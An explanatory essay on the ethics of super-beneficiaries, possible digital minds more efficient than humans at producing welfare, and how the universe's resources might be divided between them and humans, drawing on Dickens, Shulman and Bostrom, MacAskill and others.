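# How possible beings with far more welfare than humans could get a share of the universe's resources

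## The beings in question and why nobody speaks for them

A super-beneficiary is a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own welfare. No such being exists today. Philosophers discuss the possibility mainly in connection with digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have experiences and interests. They focus on these minds because a designer could free them from many of the biological limits on human happiness. If super-beneficiaries are possible, their share of the universe's resources could matter more for total welfare than anything that happens to humans. But they cannot vote, sue, bargain or own anything, so they will get a share only if people decide to provide one.

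Michael Dickens (2025), in *Will Welfareans Get to Experience the Future?*, asked how such beings would fare if everything else went well. The essay appeared in November on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It rests on two premises that Dickens calls controversial and does not try to prove. The first is linear value, which means that twice the welfare is twice as good, without limit. The second is that nothing about the human species is morally special. The premises don't require utilitarianism, since someone who believes in strict moral rules can still think that more welfare is better and want as much of it as the rules allow. If both premises hold, the best possible universe is probably full of non-human beings who are far happier than humans, have far richer experiences, or do better by whatever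 standard of welfare turns out to be right. Dickens calls these beings Welfareans.

If humanity makes advanced AI safe, solves its problems of government and ends scarcity, humans could arrange good lives for themselves, but welfareans would not exist to do the same. Dickens guesses that a handful of people would use their resources to create some, but that these would occupy a tiny percentage of the accessible universe, so the future would be less than 1% as good as it could have been.

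That figure doesn't come from a calculation, but it is easy to work out what would make it true. Suppose Welfareans get a fraction *s* of all resources, humans get the rest, and Welfareans produce *k* times as much welfare per unit. The future then has *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of the value of the best possible future. If *k* is 1,000 and *s* is 0.5%, the result is about 0.6%. If *k* is 50, the result is at least 2%, even with no Welfareans. So the guess is right only if Welfareans get a very small share and are more than a hundred times as efficient as humans, unless much of the universe goes unused or is used for things that produce no welfare.

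Dickens sees one way Welfareans might get most of the universe. Most people don't want to fill space with anything and might be content with a small part of it. But some will want to fill it with as many humans or post-humans as possible, and others with as many of their own descendants or fellow believers. Dickens expects these people to crowd the Welfareans out. Nobody knows how many of them there would be, and the Welfareans' share depends heavily on that number.

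That leaves the problems of finding out who the Welfareans are, which Dickens thinks would require more or less solving ethics, and getting them their share. Dickens rejects the obvious plan of seizing as many resources as possible now and handing them over later, arguing that a correct ethics probably forbids taking other people's things and that the people who care are too few to get far anyway. The essay proposes no other plan. One reader who replied doubted that value keeps scaling linearly at such sizes, and several said that philosophers had already discussed these beings under other names.

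### From utility monster to super-beneficiary

The oldest name for such beings is Robert Nozick's "utility monster", from 1974. He imagined a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, would seem to have to sacrifice everyone to it, which Nozick meant as an objection to utilitarianism. Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that it is hard to imagine one life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, but that a large enough population gives a similar result and is easy to imagine.

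In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) turned the thought experiment into a forecast. They replaced "monster", which they considered an insulting word for a being with unusually great needs or an unusually good life, with "super-beneficiary". A super-beneficiary only has to gain more than a human from the same resources, and doesn't need higher moral status. A "super-patient" does have higher moral status, so its interests would count for more than a human's even if they were no stronger. Some philosophers dispute that super-patients are possible, because they hold that nothing can rank above the full moral status of a human.

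Non-utilitarians face this problem too. Most people think that need gives some claim to public aid or to scarce natural resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, if so, a being with greater needs, or more to gain, would have a stronger claim than a human.

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, called computing hardware arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and its counterpart for pain "dolorium". He noted that life on Earth uses a tiny part of the Sun's energy, and that animal nervous systems use even less. Advanced computers could run conscious programs using much less energy than nervous systems do, and someone could strip those programs down to whatever produces pleasure. If a civilisation that had settled the galaxy devoted even a modest part of its resources to hedonium or dolorium, everything that humans and animals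 felt would be a negligible part of the total pleasure and pain.

Shulman assumed by default that pleasure and pain can be produced equally efficiently. Pain is easier to cause in animals because an injury can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while a single meal or mating adds little to its reproductive success. Someone designing a mind from scratch would not have to copy that imbalance. One commenter on the post suggested that pleasant states might be intrinsically harder to produce and maintain. Another warned that the amounts of hedonium and dolorium could rise together, because when a powerful group wants hedonium, its rivals can extort resources by threatening to make dolorium. This risk applies to any plan that gives super-beneficiaries rich and committed patrons.

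The EA Forum's short reference entry *Hedonium* notes that some writers use "utilitronium" as a synonym for hedonium, while others use it more broadly for whatever a utilitarian values most. Dickens dislikes "hedonium" because it sounds like a substance, when the point is that somebody is there to enjoy it. The word also assumes that welfare is pleasure, which "super-beneficiary" does not, and this difference matters for the question of whether such beings are possible.

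### Nine paths to superhuman welfare

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways a digital mind could get more welfare from resources than a human can. They assume that a suitably built computer could be conscious, though they note that on some accounts a being can have moral status without consciousness.

Shulman and Bostrom list reproductive capacity first. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow within years by as much as a human population grows in centuries. A larger population does not by itself produce more welfare per unit of energy, but a lower cost of living would. Computer hardware will probably become much cheaper to run than a human brain and body, and a digital mind can live on virtual goods, with no need for housing, transport or medicine. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that would keep one human alive for a month could instead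 sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as many years of life for the same energy, even if the digital minds are no happier than people.

Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with humanlike abilities might think thousands of times faster than a human and live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. At first, the hardware required would grow roughly in proportion to the speed. On the figures from the previous example, a mind running a thousand times faster than normal would have 1,000 years of experience in one calendar year, using the energy that would keep about eight humans alive for that year. The ratio is still 120 to 1, so the extra speed doesn't increase the welfare produced by each unit of energy, and near the limits of the technology it would reduce it. But speed does affect who can receive the welfare.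 If its income grew a thousandfold, a digital mind could spend nearly all of the increase on more life for itself, which a human couldn't do. The gain can therefore go to an individual who already exists, so even people who see no value in creating new beings have reason to count it.

Two of the paths concern pleasure. Natural selection limited human enjoyment. The pleasure of eating depends on hunger, and boredom and tolerance dull most other pleasures. A designer could leave those mechanisms out, so that a mind spent much more of its time near the top of the human range. Shulman and Bostrom call this hedonic skew. Hedonic range, which they consider more speculative, would mean states of bliss that no human brain can produce. They argue that selection may have produced pains more intense than any pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while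 a few moments of eating or mating never matter as much. An engineered mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst pains.

If welfare instead consists in getting what one wants, a designer could build minds whose preferences are easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Many philosophers would not count such an odd wish toward welfare. Shulman and Bostrom answer that digital minds could also want love, knowledge and company, which virtual reality could provide using few resources. It is harder to show that digital minds could have much stronger preferences than humans. In the standard theory, if a utility function *u* describes an agent's choices, *au* + *b* describes the same choices for any positive *a*. Multiplying someone's utilities by a thousand therefore changes nothing observable in their behaviour, so "a thousand times stronger than a human's" has no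 meaning without a common scale. A scale that gives every agent an equal say would largely rule out stronger preferences as a source of greater welfare.

Some accounts of welfare include objective goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship. A digital mind could pursue longer and more complex projects than any human, without tiring, and maintain more and deeper friendships. The last path, mind scale, applies to most accounts. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources minds use as they get bigger, it is most efficient to build a vast number of tiny minds; if it grows faster, a few giant ones. Human-sized minds are the most efficient only if something special happens at the human scale, and even then much of the human brain, such as the tissue that processes fine visual detail, seems to add little to welfare.

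Someone who rejects the hedonistic paths can accept the ones about preferences or achievement, and the path based on needing few resources to live works on nearly every view that gives digital minds moral status. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think it fairly robust that super-beneficiaries will become feasible once technology is mature. However, all nine paths depend on computers being able to have welfare.

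### How much there is to share

The accessible universe is the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. It has an edge because the expansion of space is accelerating, so even light that leaves today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph are already past that edge, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

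Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the reachable region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is near the bottom of Ord's range. These figures are upper limits because they assume travel at the speed of light. A slower ship gets proportionally less far, and volume scales with the cube of distance, so a ship at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or roughly 20 million. The figures also assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating forever.

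An online calculation, *If the stars were given out today*, divides 2 × 10²¹ stars among living people in proportion to their wealth. Each dollar brings about 4.4 million stars, and people who own less than $10,000 would each get, on average, about 3% as many stars as the Milky Way has. Because there is so much to share, Shulman and Bostrom can seriously consider a split that leaves humans 0.01%. Under a division by present wealth, beings that don't exist yet would get nothing, because they own nothing.

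There is no urgent physical deadline for dividing all this up. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, but that is one part in five billion, and Ord estimates that losing 1% would take some 50 million years. If there is a deadline, it is political. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the first allocation of star systems could last indefinitely. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owners can keep it, whether they arrived first, won it at auction or received it under an agreed principle. Owners might later sell or give away what they hold, but the starting distribution would still affect the final one.

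The usual causes of change might also be missing. Owners who do not die, because they are digital or because medicine has stopped ageing, would not have to leave their property to heirs with other ideas. Governments could also have a constitution enforced by an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches humans at nearly all economically valuable work. They would train the AGI to make enforcing the text its goal, give it the means to do so, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. This could preserve a clause that reserved galaxies for super-beneficiaries or one that excluded them.

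MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, and nobody can yet know whether star systems would be easy to defend. Distance gives a stronger reason to expect permanence. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (S. Jay Olson, 2022) shows how the radius of the accessible universe, *R*, limits travel and messages combined. A ship moving at a fraction *v* of light speed uses up *d*/*v* of that radius to reach a galaxy at distance *d*, and a signal home uses up another *d*. Ships can therefore get as far as *vR*, but the furthest settlement that can ever report back is at *vR*/(1 + *v*). By volume, the part of the civilisation that can report back is 1/(1 + *v*)³ of the whole, which is half at 26% of light speed and one eighth close to light speed. The home galaxy could send orders after the ships for a time, but for most of a fast-expanding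 civilisation it would never learn whether the settlers had followed them. Any arrangement to give super-beneficiaries a share of those regions would therefore have to be on board when the ships leave.

### When such minds might arrive

Whether super-beneficiaries could be present when people make these decisions depends partly on when they could first exist. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people about timing in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind more narrowly than many writers do, as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a human's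 capacity for welfare.

The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will create one. The median probability that this will happen was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably more likely to take part. The differences between professions support this warning. For 2040, the median was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the academics and 15% among the forecasters, though seven forecasters are too few for a firm conclusion.

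Participants then had to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system that arrives by 2040. Their median estimates implied that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. But most doubted that much digital welfare would come from individuals with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity. For these individuals' share of the total ten years after the first digital mind, the median estimate was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was zero. The doubters thought ten years was too short for the necessary breakthroughs, suspected that welfare does not grow in proportion to computing power, or found the comparison with humans meaningless. Many also saw no commercial reason to build such a mind when smaller ones are cheaper and easier to manage. But some participants saw no clear upper limit to a digital mind's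 welfare, and some thought that utilitarians might create such beings on purpose. A few would be enough to dominate the total, which helps to explain why the mean is three times the median.

These survey answers are weaker evidence against super-beneficiaries than they look. Caviola and Saad asked about the capacity of each individual, while Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary by welfare per unit of resources. A billion minds with human capacity that each needed very few resources would qualify under the cost-of-living path but would not count as super-beneficiaries in the survey. Ten years is also very short compared with the time over which anyone would use a galaxy. The answers do suggest that the largest beneficiaries would be rare or absent in the first decade, and MacAskill thinks large-scale space settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to drive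 explosive technical progress.

### Future humans, digital minds and beings who depend on the decision

Proposals to represent "future beings" often lump together three groups in very different situations. Future humans will exist unless there is a catastrophe, whatever anyone decides about distant galaxies, and they have relatives alive today who care about them. Some might even become super-beneficiaries. One reader of Dickens's essay expected people to use gene editing or brain emulation to get more pleasure out of life. Shulman and Bostrom think this would sacrifice more than designing a new mind, because a radical change to a human psyche could destroy the person it was supposed to benefit.

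Other digital minds will be created anyway because somebody has a use for them. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected companies to produce most of the early ones, but disagreed over whether this would be deliberate or a by-product of other work. These minds could speak for themselves, and most participants expected a sizeable number of them to claim consciousness or ask for rights without prompting. They would have difficulty getting people to listen. Participants expected the public to underestimate their capacity for welfare, and support for full civil rights to stay limited.

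Other beings will exist only if someone sets resources aside for them. Most of Dickens's Welfareans probably belong in this group because, as the doubters in the survey said, nobody would make money by creating them. If humanity refuses, these beings will never exist, so nobody will be worse off for the refusal.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so there is no reason to create super-beneficiaries for their own sake. Jan Narveson summed up this view by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version would also remove any moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, which most people would not accept, though they allow that a weaker version might give existing people some extra weight. They also report Nicholas Agar's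 argument that humans have reason not to create beings with greater claims than their own, because humans would then owe those beings the resources. Neither argument is a reason to refuse to share with super-beneficiaries who already exist.

The distinction affects how much we can hope for from moral progress. MHR, a commenter who replied to Dickens, was fairly optimistic. MHR argued that if there are moral facts and people can discover them, more time and intelligence should bring more advocates, as they did for women and gay people, who once had very few. MHR conceded that farmed animals fit this theory badly, because their advocates have not prevented a huge growth in suffering. Beings whose existence depends on the decision are worse placed than any of these groups. They cannot campaign for themselves, as women and gay people did, and advocates cannot film their conditions, as they can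 with farmed animals.

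## Dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They argue that C comes close to the best possible outcome by both total utilitarian and ordinary human standards.

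If super-beneficiaries produce *k* times as much welfare per unit of resources as humans do, then for a total utilitarian, C has 0.9999 + 0.0001/*k* of the value of B. When *k* is large, this is about 99.99%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans may find C at least 90% as desirable as A, because an economy of digital minds would be many orders of magnitude richer than today's.

If both figures are right, neither side has much reason to fight for everything. If humans value B at zero, they should prefer C to any contest in which their chance of getting A is below 90%. Total utilitarians value A at almost zero, so they should prefer C unless their chance of getting B is above 99.99%. The two chances can't both be that high, so at least one side always has a reason to settle, leaving aside what it might gain by threats. Shulman and Bostrom add that C is a hedge against moral error, since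 nobody can be sure which standard is correct.

### What humans would lose under policy C

The 99.99% figure follows from the definition of total utilitarianism, but the 90% figure needs an argument. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for the consultancy Arb Research, points out that Shulman and Bostrom never give one. Presumably they think that extra resources add less and less to a person's life. But Bostrom suggested in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, that an advanced civilisation might invent new, resource-intensive ways for humans to live extremely well. In that case, humans could keep benefiting from much larger amounts of resources.

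The human share under C would be enormous in absolute terms, at 2 million of the 20 billion accessible galaxies. *Our Place in a Vast Universe* (2008) gives a figure of about one hundred billion stars per galaxy, so humans would have about 2 × 10¹⁷ stars, or roughly 24 million for each person now alive. How much worse off humans would be without the rest depends on how their welfare grows with resources.

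Suppose first that human preferences are satiable, so that with *x* galaxies humanity gets *x*/(*x* + *h*) of the greatest welfare it could have, where *h* is the number of galaxies that would give it half that welfare. If *h* is one galaxy, C is 99.99995% as good for humanity as A. If *h* were 220,000 galaxies, C would still be about 90% as good.

If human welfare is a logarithmic function of resources, it never stops rising, but each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of welfare. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If humans could capture all the light from the 2 × 10²¹ stars that *A Map of the Universe* counts as reachable by radio signals, and those stars were like the Sun, A would multiply human energy use by about 10³⁴·⁶ and C would multiply it by about 10³⁰·⁶. If welfare at today's energy use is set to zero, C gives humans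 30.6/34.6, or 88%, of the welfare they would have under A.

This calculation assumes that energy is a fair measure of resources and that the human population stays about the same size. The other assumptions matter less. The answer is 89% if we use Ord's upper estimate of 10²³ stars or if zero welfare corresponds to a tenth of today's energy use.

However, the percentage makes the loss look smaller than it is. A utility function has no natural zero, so the size of the drop is more informative than the ratio. Going from A to C cuts humans' resources tenfold four times. On a logarithmic scale, humans would lose as much welfare as if they lost 99.99% of today's energy supply, although they would still be far better off than anyone is now.

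Other functions give very different answers:

| How human welfare grows with resources | Value of C compared with A |
|---|---|
| Satiable, with one galaxy enough to get halfway | 99.99995% |
| Logarithmic, counting from today's energy use | 88% |
| Square root | 1% |
| Linear | 0.01% |

The linear row applies to anyone who wants as many humans as possible, because twice the resources could support twice the people. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is therefore reasonable for people who want excellent lives for a limited population, but it is wrong by a factor of thousands for those who want as many humans as possible, the group Dickens expects to crowd out the Welfareans.

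### Moral arguments about giving them a share

On views that value good new lives for their own sake, failing to create super-beneficiaries could waste most of the future's potential value. Once they existed, a simple utilitarian would give them all resources and let humanity die out if it was no longer useful. Most other theories stop well short of this. On deontological theories, which limit what people may do even for good results, giving away one's own property is usually admirable but optional, and taking other people's is usually wrong.

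Ordinary political principles could still lead to large transfers. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone a basic income after AI has taken most jobs. If digital minds qualify and multiply quickly, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead paid for whatever did the most good, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind before it bought a day of life for a human. Arb Research replies in its critique that many countries pay disability benefits and few people consider this unfair, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. This addresses the problem with equal payments, but it doesn't show why a state should spend money on the recipients who gain least from it.

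One could hold that a community may favour its own members, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. They also doubt that such favouritism would exclude digital minds, since someone may have closer ties to a digital assistant or colleague than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

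According to the Arb Research critique, Shulman and Bostrom's climate objection to person-affecting views conflates the claim that creating happy people is morally neutral with the claim that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting the second. The objection refutes only the second, and the first is enough to deny a share of resources to beings who will exist only if we give them one.

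Asymmetric views give weight to preventing bad lives but not to creating good ones. They support strict limits on making miserable digital minds, even if humans would lose a lot as a result. Shulman and Bostrom would put such limits in any compromise, since humans can thrive without creating misery. Some asymmetric views also require that the future's total welfare not be negative. If the future were going to contain a lot of suffering, these views could require creating happy super-beneficiaries to offset it.

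Agar's case against creating beings with greater claims than humans covers moral status as well as resources. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) argues that super-patients, or "post-persons", are possible and that people should avoid anything that risks creating them. He worries that they would be morally entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit, and not only in emergencies. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Thomas Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but argues that creating them need not be wrong, because the harms could be compensated or outweighed. A guaranteed share of resources for humans would be one form of compensation. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) also objects that Agar's argument is biased in favour of ordinary persons.

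### Hong's theory for keeping humans

In *Group prioritarianism*, Frank Hong (2024) starts from the conviction that it would be wrong to sacrifice humanity to super-beneficiaries, and looks for a theory that implies this while counting only welfare. Such a theory is hard to find. Hong supposes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much welfare. Replacing the human with the ten raises both total and average welfare. It is also an improvement according to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, because the super-beneficiaries' additional welfare still counts for something. If we repeat the replacement until no humans are left, every step is an improvement on all three views.

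Strong person-affecting views avoid this conclusion, but only because populations with different members can't be compared on these views. They therefore don't imply that replacing humanity would be worse, either.

Hong proposes discounting the welfare of groups instead of individuals. If humans get a share *x* and super-beneficiaries get *y*, the value of the outcome is *g*(*x*) + *g*(*ky*), where *g* is concave, so each extra unit of welfare in a group adds less value than the one before. If *g* is the square root, the best split has *y* = *kx*, which gives humans 1/(1 + *k*) of the resources. That is about 0.1% when *k* is 1,000 and 0.01% when *k* is 10,000, the same as in policy C. If *g* is the logarithm, each group gets half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

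The theory doesn't specify which function to use, so it supports giving both groups a share but doesn't settle how large each share should be. The result also depends on what counts as a group. If each individual is a separate group, the theory reduces to prioritarianism. If humans and super-beneficiaries form one group, it again favours replacement. Hong suggests that groups matter when membership helps to explain large differences in welfare, but leaves a full account to later work.

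To avoid implying that just splitting a group in two makes the world better, Hong also treats worlds with different groups as incomparable. The theory therefore gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries, and it gives them a claim to resources only once they exist.

### Is twice as much welfare twice as good?

The total utilitarian case for C assumes that value is linear. David Manheim challenged this in a comment on Dickens's essay, arguing that a billion simulations of one wonderful experience are not a billion times as good as one. Another commenter thought that most people in effective altruism who work on these questions would disagree with him, but Manheim doubted it.

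The argument depends partly on what counts as a copy. A computer with thick wires is physically much like two computers with thinner wires running the same program side by side. Manheim argued that if two copies count double, then either thicker wires also increase a mind's moral importance or the distance between the copies does, and both seem strange. Toby Crisford used to be confident that identical copies add nothing, but he became less sure because that view seems to conflict with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

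Dickens disagreed with Manheim about copies but did not think the point was crucial, guessing that the accessible universe could hold something like 10⁴⁰ beings who all had different experiences, with the worst only slightly worse than the best. There are enough possible combinations for this, since 133 independent yes-or-no features can distinguish 10⁴⁰ experiences. Manheim accepted that this would be a very different universe, but thought coordinating across galaxies would be practically impossible.

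A theory that also discounts near-copies is harder to satisfy. William MacAskill proposes one, developed with Christian Tarsney, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He first shows why standard theories prefer copies. Suppose a world contains many different, excellent lives, and each is raised to the welfare level of the best, which benefits everyone not already at that level. If only welfare levels matter, the resulting world is exactly as good as one with the same number of copies of the best life. The world of copies is therefore better than the original, varied world, which MacAskill finds hard to believe.

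On the Saturation View, we can picture all possible kinds of experience as a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its place on the map and the area just around it. Each further experience of the same kind adds less brightness than the last, and the brightness has an upper limit. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones. In MacAskill's simplified example with nine places, endless copies of one experience are never worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

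This could change the best split considerably. In the example, welfare *w* at one place produces brightness *w*/(*w* + 1). If using all the universe's resources would bring every place to 90% of its maximum brightness, using half would bring each place to about 82%. Super-beneficiaries could therefore give up half the resources and lose only about 9% of the value. The view also gives a reason to keep humans, whose experiences might light up places that super-beneficiaries leave dark.

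But the limit may be too high to matter. MacAskill suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies (10³⁶) to get halfway to the limit, and that value might grow almost linearly with the number of copies until then. Even Dickens's 10⁴⁰ beings would stay in the nearly linear range if they were spread over many very different kinds of experience. If they were all slight variations on one kind, most of them would add little.

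If the Saturation View also limits how much bad experiences can count, then adding more of one kind of torment to a world that already contains enough of it makes that world almost no worse. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against the view. If suffering instead adds up without limit, a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia, which is a problem the view was meant to solve.

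*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) gives a different reason to keep reasoning as if value were linear. On the average view, for example, if *N* lives already exist with average welfare *A*, adding *n* lives with total welfare *S* changes the average by (*S* − *nA*)/(*N* + *n*). When *N* is much larger than *n*, the denominator hardly changes, so each new life affects the average by an amount that hardly depends on the other new lives. The paper argues that real background populations, which include quintillions of insects and other animals at any one time, may be large enough for this to matter in practice. But 10⁴⁰ digital minds would far outnumber all the animals that have ever lived on Earth, so the result would hold for them only if there were even larger populations elsewhere.

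### Nearby space for humans, distant space for others

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes to divide the universe by distance from Earth. It contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children or going to parties, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising total welfare. Mundane values can be satisfied with human-scale resources and mostly concern the near future and places close to Earth. Any amount of resources, anywhere and at any time, can serve exotic values. So Earth would remain a familiar world without its atrocities, and each shell of space further out would be stranger. Super-beneficiaries would live in one of the outer shells. The outermost might contain nobody, only matter arranged to satisfy some ideal.

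A bargaining example in the essay shows why both sides might agree. One side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the other side's values are the reverse. If they split both kinds equally, each gets 50.5. If each takes the kind it values more, each gets 100 out of a possible 101.

Humans might get much less space this way than under policy C. The essay suggests that nearby resources might extend to the local cluster of galaxies, and clusters contain at most about 1,000 galaxies. Humans would get 2,000 times as many under C. But on the logarithmic function, 1,000 galaxies would be worth about 79% as much as policy A.

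The essay's author estimates the probability of this outcome at about 5%, by multiplying the probabilities of four premises:

- Resources go to whoever values them most (75%).
- Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when people divide the universe (50%).
- The two kinds of values still want different resources at that time (45%).
- The division lasts (30%).

The second premise fails if one set of values wins outright, or if a misaligned AI wants the distant galaxies too. The third fails if people with mundane values start to want distant galaxies. They might tell an AI to make them as rich as possible, or they might compete with their neighbours to own the most stars. The author replies that status usually depends on the price of what people own, and nearby space would be expensive because it is scarce.

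One commenter complained that the author had started from an attractive future and worked backwards to the arguments, which the author accepted. The commenter also expected any war over values to end with one side taking everything, and argued that some people's ideal worlds are intolerable to others. For example, the commenter said, someone who sees nature as a mass of suffering can't compromise with someone who sees a world managed by AI as torture. The author replied that people who worry most about suffering usually care about its total amount, so they would care more about distant space than about Earth. But the author had no answer for people who most want to end suffering on Earth, and conceded that rival claims to a sacred site could not both be met.

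The most serious objection for super-beneficiaries comes from a later commenter on *Stratified Utopia*, who predicted that many long-term values would compete for the distant shells. Another commenter imagined people staying on Earth while millions of copies of them lived in space. Super-beneficiaries could therefore be crowded out, as Dickens fears, even if the distant galaxies are left to exotic values.

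### Making the division last

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future that is good for both humans and super-beneficiaries than to stop one group from overriding the other later. Before super-beneficiaries exist, humans can break any promise to them without fear of retaliation. Afterwards, humans would be a tiny minority among faster and more capable minds, who could outvote them wherever each mind had a vote.

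Distance would give humans some protection if it made their territory easier to defend than to attack. *Stratified Utopia* adds that an AI controlling the resources might be able to make credible commitments, and that firewalls could block offers or arguments from distant minds that might change the values of people near Earth. The firewalls would also keep those people ignorant of better lives elsewhere, so *Stratified Utopia* suggests moving them outwards when they die, if they would want this on reflection. None of these safeguards would help if attack were easier than defence and one side began to want what the other had.

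Shulman and Bostrom propose having the majority protect the minority. Humans would create a supermajority of digital minds who have very good lives, want to uphold the agreement, and would design later generations to want the same. The agreement would last as long as each generation passed on this commitment.

They test such arrangements by asking whether we would accept them among humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births or make parents pay a deposit towards each child's needs. Similar limits on digital minds would not necessarily be discriminatory. The test relies on the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that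 this principle protects digital minds less than it seems to, since people who believe only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept it and still deny digital minds any moral status.

Designing minds to agree is harder to justify. Parents teach their children values, but many people would object to parents who edited an embryo's genes to make the child obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering a child and designing a digital mind. Children develop some character even if nobody designs it, whereas programmers have to choose a digital mind's goals and may as well choose ones with good results. An engineered human might also have buried desires that conflict with the engineered ones, while a digital mind could have a mild respect for human interests that caused no inner conflict and left it free to pursue its own life. They don't claim these differences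 settle the matter.

The first difference shows only that programmers must choose some goals, not that they are entitled to choose goals that favour themselves. The second difference addresses a worry about the mind's welfare but leaves the worry about consent unanswered. Engineers who can make a mind content with 99.99% of the universe could probably make it content with nothing, so its agreement is no evidence that the split is fair.

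## Whether altruists would give the share or trade for it

Policy C needs someone to propose it and enough powerful people to accept it. Most of those in power might come to value super-beneficiaries for their own sake and give them a share. Otherwise, a minority who valued them might trade with everyone else for it. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine both routes in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They write about the best possible future in general, so their arguments apply to super-beneficiaries only if that future would contain many such beings, as Dickens believes.

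MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value, which is also Dickens's guess. The arguments in the essay raised MacAskill's estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%. He and Moorhouse think trade is the more likely route, because they doubt that most people will ever agree on what is best.

### Hopes for an altruistic majority

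A majority would give the share freely only if most people with power found out what makes the future good and cared enough to act on it. They would have to want whatever is best, even if it was unfamiliar. Someone who wants to help the poor or protect nature may not want that, and might carry on as before after learning that something else was better. Still, a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

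One reason for hope is moral progress. Over the past few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and accepted democracy and civil rights. If people changed their minds because they became wiser and better educated, they may keep improving. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that we judge the past by modern values, so history will look like progress whatever direction it took. Liberal values may have spread because industrial economies rewarded liberal societies, which might stop once human labour has no economic value. Progress also looks less steady from some moral viewpoints. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, and a total utilitarian could count the absence of those additional people as an enormous loss. Much of the progress also came from groups who campaigned for themselves, which beings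 who don't yet exist can't do.

OscarD, commenting on the forum summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, was more hopeful. OscarD suggested that richer and happier people have more time and emotional capacity for ethics, and that a few people who seek the truth might slowly draw everyone else towards it over many generations. Moorhouse answered that for the very rich, thinking about ethics still competes with other ways to spend their leisure, and that the ideas that spread best may not be the truest. OscarD replied that the truth-seekers could still have this influence as long as truth spreads at least as well as error. But this would take generations, and people might divide up the galaxies before it had much effect.

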